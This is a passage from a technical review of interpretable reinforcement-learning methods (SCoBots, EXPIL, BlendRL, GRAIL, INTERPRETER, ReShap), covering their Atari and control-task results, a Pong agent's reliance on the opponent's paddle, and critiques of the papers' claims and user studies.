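1. An object extractor lists the objects and their properties, such as type, current and previous position, size, orientation and colour. The experiments used OCAtari for this.
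2. A set of fixed functions calculates relations from these properties. They include the horizontal and vertical distance between two objects, an object's speed, and the point on one object's path that lies nearest to another object.
3. A policy chooses the action from these relations and, if allowed, the original properties.

A "concept bottleneck" is a stage that limits the policy to quantities a person can name. To learn the policy, Delfosse and colleagues trained a small neural network with PPO for 20 million frames, then copied it into a decision tree with VIPER.

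A decision tree that receives the difference between two heights as an input doesn't need a series of tests to compare them. A neural network can calculate the difference itself. When Delfosse and colleagues removed such relations from the inputs, the trees did worse in six of nine Atari games, while the networks did noticeably worse in only one.

But the number of relations grows quickly with the number of objects. Ten objects form 45 pairs, which gives 90 horizontal and vertical distances. An expert can therefore remove objects, properties, relations or actions that seem irrelevant before training. For Pong, the experts kept only positions, distances and velocities. For Kangaroo and Skiing, they limited the policy to the two nearest objects of each type.

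The experts could also add rewards based on the relations. In Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo climbs ladders to rescue her joey from monkeys, but an agent can earn more by staying on the bottom floor and punching monkeys. The added reward favoured moving left on some floors, right on others, and upwards everywhere, which comes close to describing the route. With this reward, the agents completed the level.

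In Skiing, the agent has to pass between pairs of flags. The researchers first gave it an extra reward for being near the flags, but the trained agent stopped between them, so they added a reward for speed.

The next table compares a pixel-based network, SCoBots with all the concepts, and SCoBots with expert guidance (pruning and, in some games, extra rewards). Times are in hours on a computer with one graphics card.

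| Game | Score, network | Score, all concepts | Score, guided | Hours, network | Hours, all concepts | Hours, guided |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 10.9 | 7.7 | 5.7 |
| Boxing | 90.3 | 97.1 | 69.0 | 11.3 | 7.5 | 7.4 |
| Kangaroo | 790 | 2,777 | 4,050 | 10.7 | 21.4 | 6.0 |
| Seaquest | 837 | 1,055 | 2,411 | 10.9 | 25.2 | 8.9 |
| Skiing | −23,004 | −23,004 | −6,530 | 10.6 | 8.6 | 7.0 |

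Pruning used human knowledge to reduce training time. In Kangaroo and Seaquest, which have many objects, it cut training time by about two thirds. Over all nine games, training SCoBots took an average of 12.5 hours without pruning and 7.6 hours with it, compared with 10.8 hours for the neural network. SCoBots' training times were therefore comparable to the network's, at least with a fast object extractor.

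The scores are harder to interpret. Guidance lowered the score in Boxing, and the large gain in Skiing came with an extra reward that the network did not receive. The network's results also depend heavily on the version of the game. These experiments used a version that sometimes repeats the previous action at random. In an older version, the same kind of network scored 13,297 in Kangaroo, far more than any agent in the table.

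SCoBots can tolerate some errors in the object list. Delfosse and colleagues hid each object 5 per cent of the time and shifted its position by about 3 pixels. The neural version of SCoBots learned about as well as it did without these errors in every game except Kangaroo. In *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024), Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting later replaced OCAtari with an object detector that learns without labels, and replaced the final tree with a set of rules. The detector removes the need to decode each game's memory, but people still define the relations.

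### The opponent's paddle

In the best-known SCoBots result, Delfosse and colleagues examined the tree of a Pong agent trained without expert guidance and followed the tests that led to one of its moves. The move depended on the vertical distance between the two paddles, and the agent largely ignored the ball.

They then watched the opponent more closely and realised that the game makes its paddle follow the ball with a slight delay. To measure this, they let a random agent play for 100,000 frames, recorded the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle every ten frames, and found a correlation of 0.996. The paddle may even be a better guide than the ball, because the ball flickers on the screen and the paddle doesn't.

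To confirm the fault, Delfosse and colleagues tested the trained agents in two changed versions of the game. In one, the opponent was invisible but still playing. In the other, it stood still after returning the ball, so its position no longer showed where the ball was going. With the opponent hidden, the scores of both the SCoBots and the pixel-based networks fell to the level of random play.

Importance maps had not revealed the problem, because the networks' maps highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect from an agent that plays sensibly.

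Hiding the opponent is an imperfect test for the networks. A network that has never seen a screen without a second paddle might fail only because the image is unfamiliar. The version with the motionless opponent is better because every object stays visible. For the SCoBots, the tree also provides direct evidence.

Removing the opponent from the list of objects before training fixed the problem. The new agents played well whether or not the opponent was hidden, and they averaged 17.5 in the normal game, compared with 17.2 before. They won by hitting steep shots that the opponent struggled to reach, so they did not need to know where it was.

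In this case, people read the policy and found a fault that opaque networks probably shared, and correcting it did not reduce performance. But someone had to recognise that the test was suspicious, and removing the opponent meant training new agents, whereas people can correct an INTERPRETER program by hand. The repair worked because Pong can be won without watching the opponent. In a game where the opponent's position mattered, deleting it would have removed useful information along with the shortcut.

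### EXPIL: building predicates from distance and direction

NUDGE needs a person to come up with predicates such as "close by" before training starts. *EXPIL* (Sha, Shindo and colleagues, 2024) tries to learn such predicates from recordings of a trained agent. People supply only two general measurements, the distance between two objects and the direction from one to the other. EXPIL divides each measurement into short ranges and turns every range into a predicate, such as "the distance is between 0 and 1".

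Most of these predicates are useless, so EXPIL scores each one for each action. Its necessity is its average truth value over the states in which the trained agent took that action:

necessity = (1/n) Σ r(s)

Here r(s) is the predicate's truth value in state s, and n is the number of such states. If the agent jumped 200 times and an enemy was less than 1 unit away in 150 of them, the predicate's necessity for jumping is 0.75. But a predicate that is always true would score 1, so EXPIL also checks how often a rule holds in states where the agent did something else.

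EXPIL combines the best predicates into rules, then joins rules to form broader predicates. For example, it can merge the ranges 0–1, 1–2 and 2–3 into "the distance is less than 3", which is roughly what a person would mean by "close by". The number of possible combinations doubles with each added rule, and ten rules can form 1,013 groups of two or more.

Sha and colleagues report that EXPIL did better than both neural networks and earlier logic-based agents in games that require reasoning about objects. It still needs a list of objects with their types, the two measurements, the ranges, and a trained agent or human expert to record. It can invent a predicate such as "has the key" from distance and direction only if the key's position happens to reveal it. Invented predicates have no names, so the reader must work out what their ranges mean.

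### BlendRL: leaving part of the policy to a network

Rules are a poor way to describe split-second reactions, such as lining up a punch. BlendRL therefore keeps a neural network in the finished policy. The network works from pixels, while a set of logic rules works from objects. The probability of an action a is

π(a) = β π_network(a) + (1 − β) π_rules(a)

The weight β depends on the situation. In Kangaroo, one set of rules increases β when a monkey or a falling coconut is near and decreases it when nothing is around. If β is 0.8, and the network gives punching a probability of 0.7 and the rules give it 0.1, the agent punches with probability 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.58. Training adjusts the network, the rule weights and β together, and an extra term in the objective discourages the agent from relying on only the network or only the rules.

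The language model GPT-4o writes the predicates, the functions behind them and the rules, but it mostly translates human knowledge into logic. Shindo and colleagues described every rule to it in English and gave it examples from a trained NUDGE agent to show the format. For Kangaroo, their instructions include going right to the ladder if the player is to its left and on the same level. The instructions also specify when the network should take over.

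The researchers left some facts out of the rules, such as the kangaroo's ability to punch, so that the network had to learn them. In the table, 0 is the score of random play and 100 is that of a human player. In Donkey Kong, the player climbs towards a captive princess while avoiding barrels.

| Game | DQN | PPO | NUDGE | SCoBots | BlendRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kangaroo | 98.4 | 26.1 | 112.1 | 149.7 | 474.4 |
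| Seaquest | 61.3 | 14.8 | −3.6 | 52.2 | 94.7 |
| Donkey Kong | 3.5 | 28.4 | 1.7 | 5.8 | 48.4 |

BlendRL did best in all three games, and NUDGE did slightly worse than random play in Seaquest, where it faced many enemies. These percentages do not match those in other papers. Guided SCoBots reach 52 per cent of the human level in Seaquest in this table, but only about 12 per cent when calculated from the raw scores that Delfosse and colleagues published. The two papers probably used different human scores or different agents, so the figures are useful mainly for comparisons within the table.

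When Shindo and colleagues removed the enemies or barrels, the PPO networks scored 0 in all three games. BlendRL averaged 187 points in Kangaroo, 113 in Seaquest and 263 in Donkey Kong, though its scores varied widely between runs. BlendRL's rules still led the agent towards its goal, whereas the PPO networks had learned to earn points mainly by fighting.

BlendRL is only partly readable. A person can see from the rules when the network takes over, but not why it then chooses a particular action. The network takes over in the most dangerous moments, when an explanation might be most useful. In Seaquest, the trained agent relied more and more on its network as the game went on and enemies became more numerous.

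### GRAIL: learning what "left of" means

Even a simple predicate can need a different definition in each game. In Kangaroo, being "left of" a ladder is only useful if the player is on the same floor. In Seaquest, a diver can be to the left at any depth. In Skiing, the relevant reference point is the middle of the gap between two flags. *GRAIL* (Shindo, Rößler and colleagues, 2026) starts with the names of the predicates and learns their meanings by playing.

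GRAIL extends BlendRL. It replaces the fixed function behind each spatial predicate with a small neural network. The network receives the horizontal and vertical offsets between two objects, divided by the width and height of the screen, and returns a truth value between 0 and 1.

Reward alone is not enough to train these networks properly. An agent could swap the meanings of "left" and "right" and still play well if its rules compensated. GRAIL therefore asks a language model to write an ordinary definition of each predicate as a short piece of code. During training, it compares the learned predicate with this definition over a grid of possible offsets and penalises differences:

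L = L_BlendRL + (1 − γt/T) c L_difference

Here t is the current training step and T is the total number of steps. The constant c sets the strength of the penalty, and γ (not the discount factor here) sets how quickly it fades. If γ is 1, the penalty has half its original strength midway through training and disappears by the end. The definition therefore guides the predicate early in training, and experience can later adapt the predicate to the game.

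Shindo and colleagues trained GRAIL in two stages because learning the predicates and the complete policy together proved too circular. The agent cannot tell whether a rule is useful until it knows what the predicates mean, but it learns their meaning only by using the rules.

1. Remove the enemies, switch off the network that plays from pixels, and reward only major achievements such as reaching the joey. Learn the predicates for 10 million steps while the weights of the rules stay fixed.
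2. Restore the enemies, freeze the predicates, and train the rest of the policy for 60 million steps. Completing a level earns 20 points, and any other reward earns 1.

In Kangaroo, the learned meanings of "left" and "right" formed horizontal bands that matched the floors. In Skiing, they formed diagonal areas above the flags, because a skier has to start turning before reaching them. Shindo and colleagues report that GRAIL matched or beat agents with hand-written predicates in the simplified games. In the full games, earning points traded off against completing the main goal.

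GRAIL removes the need to fine-tune each definition by hand, but it still needs a lot of preparation. OCAtari supplies the objects, language models write the rules and initial definitions, and people design the simplified games and their rewards. The researchers tried four strengths for the penalty and reported the best. If each trial ran for the full 10 million steps, the first stage took 40 million steps per game for each language model tested.

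The papers differ on how much of this work people did before. Shindo and colleagues describe BlendRL's predicate functions as hand-written, but the BlendRL paper attributes them to GPT-4o.

A rule with a learned predicate can still contain a familiar phrase such as "left of the ladder", but a neural network determines when it is true, so a person has to check the network's output as well as the rule. Because the network has only two inputs, a coloured map can show its output for every possible offset, and a reader can check the predicate's meaning at a glance. A predicate relating three objects would need four inputs, which a single map could not show.

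## INTERPRETER: an attempt to avoid both costs

INTERPRETER, introduced in the 2024 paper that criticized the earlier methods, doesn't use NUDGE's predicates or the hand-picked relations and expert pruning of SCoBots. It starts from the same kind of named objects but gives the learner only one general type of extra test, on the difference between two quantities. It then trains a decision tree to copy a trained neural network and converts the tree into a short Python program. Kohler and colleagues describe this as extraction "without human priors" that takes a few minutes.

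### From a network to a program

The method needs a trained network, an environment and a limit on the number of leaves.

1. Hide every quantity that never changes, such as the horizontal positions of the paddles in Pong.
2. For every pair of remaining quantities, add their difference as a new quantity.
3. Let the network play for 10,000 steps, and record the states and its actions. In later rounds, let the latest tree play instead, and label each state with the action the network would have taken.
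4. Use CART to fit a tree to all the data gathered so far. Return to step 3 until there are ten trees.
5. Test the ten trees and keep the one that earns the most reward.
6. Rewrite this tree as nested if-statements in Python, and merge branches where this shortens the program.

Steps 3 to 5 are DAgger with an ordinary tree learner, plus VIPER's weighting if the network has a Q-function. The first tree learns from 10,000 examples and the tenth from 100,000.

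Step 2 deals with the staircase problem by letting a single test compare the ball's height with the paddle's. Without such comparisons, no tree came close to the network's performance on Atari games, even with many more nodes.

But p quantities have p(p − 1)/2 pairwise differences. Seaquest's object list contains 172 quantities, which would give 14,706 differences. Step 1 leaves 54 quantities and 1,431 differences. When Kohler and colleagues skipped step 1, the computer ran out of memory in games with many objects, such as Seaquest and Kangaroo, and they counted these failures as random play. Much of the improvement they report from hiding constant quantities may therefore come from making the calculation possible rather than from better trees.

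### Reading the Pong program

The published Pong program scores 15.5 out of 21. Here it is in ordinary notation, where "player", "ball" and "opponent" are heights and "ballX" is the ball's horizontal position.

```
if player − ball ≤ −0.59
then if ballX ≤ −0.61 then up
     else if player − ball ≤ −0.81 then down
     else stay
else if ballX ≤ 0.05
     then if opponent ≤ 0.25 then down
          else up
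     else if ballX − ball > −0.20
             and player − ball > −0.43 then up
     else stay
```

Screen coordinates start at the top, so a smaller height value means a higher position. The player's paddle is on the right. When the ball is on that side (ballX above 0.05), the program does one of three things.

| Player − ball | Action |
|---|---|
| −0.81 or less (paddle far above the ball) | Down |
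| Between −0.81 and −0.43 | Stay |
| Above −0.43 | Up, if ballX − ball is also above −0.20 |

The program thus follows the ball and keeps the paddle's value a little below the ball's. The middle range is not centred on zero, possibly because the positions are normalised, meaning they are on an adjusted scale instead of in pixels. If each quantity has its own scale, a difference of zero need not mean that the paddle and the ball are level.

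The program is harder to understand when the ball is on the opponent's side. Unless the paddle is far above the ball, the paddle's direction then depends only on the opponent. The paddle moves down if the opponent is high and up if the opponent is low. Readers can see this test in the program, but they can't tell from the program why it is a good idea. SCoBots had already exposed this dependence on the opponent, which here is confined to one of six if-statements.

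Step 2 subtracts every quantity from every other, whether or not the result means anything. The test on "ballX − ball", for example, subtracts a vertical position from a horizontal one. Kohler and colleagues argue that differences remain easy to understand because they represent quantities such as a distance along one axis. Many do, but three of the twelve differences in the published Seaquest program mix the two axes. One subtracts a submarine's earlier horizontal position from a shark's height.

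### How well the programs performed

On simple control tasks and in Asterix, Pong and Space Invaders, programs with as few as 16 nodes could outscore the networks they copied. Programs with 64 nodes (counting both tests and leaves) matched or beat the networks in six of eight Atari games. Kohler and colleagues call the scores in the other two comparable, but also report that no program with up to 64 nodes could match the network in Tennis.

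On simulated robots, the programs performed as well as the networks for HalfCheetah and Swimmer but failed to control Walker2d and Hopper. When a network had not learned its task, as with some of the DQN networks, the program copied from it also performed poorly.

Ringer and Tokic's results provide a partial check, because they made their trees with an approach from Kohler's 2024 work, presumably this one. Their Swimmer tree scored 355, the same as its network, but their half-cheetah tree scored far below its network, even though it was allowed to be much larger. The reported match on half-cheetah therefore needs confirmation.

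Most of the extraction time went into running the environments, not into fitting the trees.

### Correcting the programs by hand

In Seaquest, the programs left the divers behind, as did the networks they copied. Kohler and colleagues added one rule at the top of a 32-node program. The rule sends the submarine up if the horizontal position of an object called "diver_0" is greater than zero, presumably because this value is zero until a diver is on board. The edited program saved at least one diver in 98.5 per cent of cases, up from 18.6 per cent.

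The rule is easy to add, but it takes priority over everything else, so the submarine heads for the surface even if a shark is in the way. The person who wrote it also had to know how the object list represents a diver on board.

For Pong, they changed the one test that used the opponent's height so that it used the ball's height instead. Without retraining, the edited program did equally well in the normal game and kept its performance in the version with the motionless opponent.

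The Tennis edit required more thought. Players can be on either side of the net, and the network used a different strategy for each side. Kohler and colleagues extracted one 32-node program for each side and wrote a test that chooses between them by checking whether the player or the opponent is higher on the screen. The combined program outperformed single programs with 32 and 64 nodes.

CART could have chosen the same test, because the difference between the two players' heights was among its inputs, but it picks tests one at a time and did not find this way of dividing the task. The improvement thus came from a person supplying part of the program's outline, as Verma and colleagues did with their sketch for NDPS.

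In a fourth example, INTERPRETER copied a human policy instead of a neural network. An expert's rule for growing maize in a simulator applies 27, 35 and 54 units of fertiliser on days 39, 45 and 80 after sowing. INTERPRETER produced a program with five tests that reproduces this rule perfectly. An agricultural expert confirmed that the quantities the program uses make sense. But its tests subtract different kinds of quantities from each other, such as the number of days since planting from an amount of nitrogen, and the program is harder to understand than the rule stated in words.

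### Speed and first impressions

Kohler and colleagues used two measures of readability, one of which was the time a policy takes to choose an action. They state an average of 79 microseconds for the Python programs, but the detailed results in their appendix average 7.9, so the 79 probably has a misplaced decimal point. The same trees took 236 microseconds in scikit-learn, a standard machine-learning library, and the neural networks took 466.

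By the corrected figure, the programs were about 59 times as fast as the networks. They were also 30 times as fast as the library's version of the same trees. Speed can therefore be a misleading measure of how hard a policy is to follow, because both versions make essentially the same tests and most of the difference between them must come from the surrounding software.

The other measure was a questionnaire in which nineteen machine-learning practitioners looked at four Pong policies, from INTERPRETER, NUDGE, SCoBots and INSIGHT. They rated from 0 to 10 how well they could tell which inputs mattered, follow how the policy used them, check that it acted for the right reasons, and correct it. INTERPRETER received the highest ratings on all four questions, and NUDGE came second.

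Unlike the participants in Silva and colleagues' study, these practitioners did not have to work out what any policy would do. Under the instructions, they only had to understand the principle of each policy and did not need to read it carefully. INTERPRETER's example was the short program above, while the SCoBots policy filled two panels with dozens of numerical conditions. The researchers had also renamed INTERPRETER's actions "up" and "down", but left those of SCoBots as "left" and "right" with a note explaining what they meant. The ratings show that practitioners preferred the look of INTERPRETER's program, but do not show that they understood it better.

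### Eight methods compared

Kohler and colleagues summarise the field in a table, reworded here in plain language. They call a policy "interpretable" if a person can simulate it, and "explainable" if a person can only trace how it reached a decision. "Policy" and "Q" indicate what a method needs from a trained network.

| Method | Needs | Actions | Tested on | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTERPRETER | Policy or Q | Any | All kinds of task | Interpretable |
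| VIPER | Policy and Q | Discrete | Toy problems | Explainable |
| PIRL (NDPS) | Policy or Q, primitives | Any | Toy problems | Interpretable |
| SCoBots | Policy or Q, primitives, language model | Any | Atari | Interpretable |
| NUDGE | Primitives | Discrete | Atari | Interpretable |
| INSIGHT | Language model | Discrete | Atari | Explainable |
| CUSTARD | Primitives | Discrete | Toy problems | Interpretable |
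| π-PRL | Primitives | Any | All kinds of task | Explainable |

The paper's table and text differ in two places. According to the text, NUDGE learned only on toy problems, but the table lists Atari. The table is correct, because NUDGE played Asterix and Freeway. The introduction names PIRL among methods that might need only an oracle, but the table lists primitives as well. The table is also more accurate here, because PIRL's search failed without a sketch built around PID controllers.

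Other entries are doubtful. The table lists no trained network for NUDGE, although NUDGE uses one to choose its candidate rules. It lists only toy problems for VIPER, whose tests included Atari Pong and half-cheetah, and for PIRL, which drove a car in an existing racing simulator.

The table's most important omission is the list of named objects. Without that entry, INTERPRETER appears to need only a network, but on Atari it also relies on OCAtari, as SCoBots did.

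### INTERPRETER under its own charge

INTERPRETER's few minutes of extraction cover 100,000 recorded steps and the runs that test the trees. Training its Atari networks took 20 million steps, 200 times the number recorded for extraction. The networks behind SCoBots trained for no more than 20 million steps, so INTERPRETER has no obvious advantage in total computing. For the robots and simple control tasks, Kohler and colleagues downloaded networks that other people had already trained and placed in a public collection.

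The claim about human priors is better supported. INTERPRETER needs no predicates, grammar, special rewards or ready-made skills, and it uses the same procedure for a robot and a video game. The differences in step 2 are a design choice that suits games where relative position matters, but Kohler and colleagues made that choice once and applied it to all tasks.

INTERPRETER still relies on the knowledge built into OCAtari's list of objects. Kohler and colleagues concede that a program can't use what the list leaves out, such as a maze wall, and that it is generally hard to identify which quantities a task requires. "Without human priors" is accurate only if one takes the list for granted. The edits also used human knowledge. The Tennis edit was needed to improve a program that the automatic method could not get right within its size limit.

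### Comparing readability without people

In their 2025 comparison, Kohler and colleagues rewrote every policy as plain code so that software libraries would not affect the speed test. They found that no type of policy best balanced performance and readability on every task. A tree with tests on differences may suit Pong, while a formula or an ordinary tree may suit another task. None of their baseline policies solved Seaquest. The edited INTERPRETER program had rescued its divers in that game, but saving one diver is evidently much easier than mastering it.

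They also cite user studies in which people found ordinary trees easier to read than oblique ones. This is evidence against INTERPRETER's main design choice, but it isn't decisive, because one test on a difference can replace many tests on single quantities. The fairest comparison would be between a short oblique tree and a longer ordinary tree that plays equally well.

Running time and size can measure how much work a policy involves, but not whether its inputs mean anything. A computer subtracts a submarine's horizontal position from a shark's height as quickly as it subtracts one height from another, so by these measures a test of the first difference is as readable as a test of the second.

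### ReShap: small trees over unnamed quantities

Qian, Guo and Zhao (2026), in *ReShap*, avoid the hand-made object list altogether. Their method takes its inputs from the neural network it copies.

1. Train a network to play from the screen image. Part of it condenses four successive frames into 16 numbers, called F1 to F16.
2. Let the network play 1,000 episodes. Record the 16 numbers and the chosen action at every step.
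3. Calculate how much each number contributed to each decision.
4. Fit a readable policy to the recorded numbers and actions. Qian and colleagues try a decision tree, linear regression and logistic regression, which gives each action a score based on a weighted sum.

Step 3 uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for dividing credit among the members of a team. The Shapley value of a number is its average effect on the decision over every order in which the numbers could become known. Suppose there are only two numbers, and the network gives "left" a probability of 0.5 if neither is known, 0.7 if only the first is, 0.6 if only the second is, and 0.9 if both are. Learning the first number adds 0.2 if the second is still unknown and 0.3 if the second is already known, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The second number's Shapley value is 0.15, and the two add up to 0.4, the full increase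 from 0.5 to 0.9.

These values only help to explain the finished policy. Step 4 doesn't use them, so the policy comes from plain behavioural cloning, without the corrections that DAgger makes.

The table shows the return of each copied policy as a percentage of the network's return. It leaves out A2C (advantage actor-critic, another algorithm for training networks) on the two Atari games, because those networks repeated a single action throughout and were trivial to copy.

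| Task | Network | Decision tree | Logistic regression | Linear regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ms. Pac-Man | PPO | about 100 | 74.1 | 64.3 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | DQN | about 100 | 87.1 | 41.9 |
| Road Runner | PPO | 102.7 | 107.0 | about 0 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 98.9 | 90.5 | about 0 |
| Lunar lander | PPO | 81.8 | 99.1 | −258.1 |
| Lunar lander | A2C | 55.0 | 44.9 | −598.8 |
| Lunar lander | DQN | 45.6 | 198.4 | −1,471.0 |

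Linear regression did badly because it treats action numbers as quantities, as if action 7 lay halfway between actions 6 and 8. The trees did well on the Atari games, despite behavioural cloning's usual weakness. One likely reason is that the network has already done the difficult work of turning the image into 16 useful numbers.

That work stays hidden, however, because the tree replaces only the last stage of the network, and the image-processing part must keep running to supply the tree's inputs. In one decision from the published Ms. Pac-Man tree, the agent takes action 7 because F13 (6.81) is above 0.81, F7 (0) is not above 1.97, and F11 (11.71) is not above 20.08. Anyone can follow these steps, but they don't show anything about ghosts, pellets or walls.

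Qian and colleagues also had a language model explain the decision. Its explanation was that the agent chose action 7 because F13 was above its threshold and the other two were below theirs. The model could only repeat the tree because it had no descriptive names to use.

The lunar-lander tree shows how much the names matter. Its inputs are physical quantities, so the same method produces tests a person can understand. On one path, the main engine fires if the craft is falling, isn't rotating too far one way, and is falling faster than 0.1.

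These printed trees have only three levels because Qian and colleagues cut them down to make them legible. They measured the returns with the full trees, so a printed tree might not earn the reported score.

Qian and colleagues also ran a study with 50 participants, who saw Ms. Pac-Man states alongside a decision tree, worked out the tree's action in four cases and rated their trust in it from 1 to 5. This is a more demanding test than INTERPRETER's questionnaire, but they publish the answers, times and trust ratings only as charts, with no averages and no comparison with another type of policy.

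Also, the participants probably did not see a ReShap tree. The four questions give values for features 2, 4 and 12, many of them in the thousands. The published tree starts with F13, F7 and F11 and has thresholds no higher than about 20, so nobody could use it to answer the questions.

The questions fit a tree from an earlier method. *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2026) describes a tree that tests feature 12 against 14,173, feature 4 against 2,305 and feature 2 against 6,695. In the second question, these features have the values 6,893, 765 and 6,188, all below their thresholds, which leads to action 7.

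The earlier method grouped states by their Shapley values and trained its tree on just 36 states from the borders between groups. Qian and Zhao reported a similar study with 30 participants who had training in reinforcement learning. The larger study probably reused the earlier method's tree. If so, its results provide no evidence about the trees in the table above.

Even perfect answers would show only that people can compare three numbers with three thresholds. This satisfies Lipton's standard of simulatability but not decomposability, which requires the inputs to be meaningful. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that their features have no clear meaning and plan to use models trained on both images and text to supply one. Such a model would do the work that OCAtari's developers did by hand, but somebody would still have to check that each name fits the quantity it describes.
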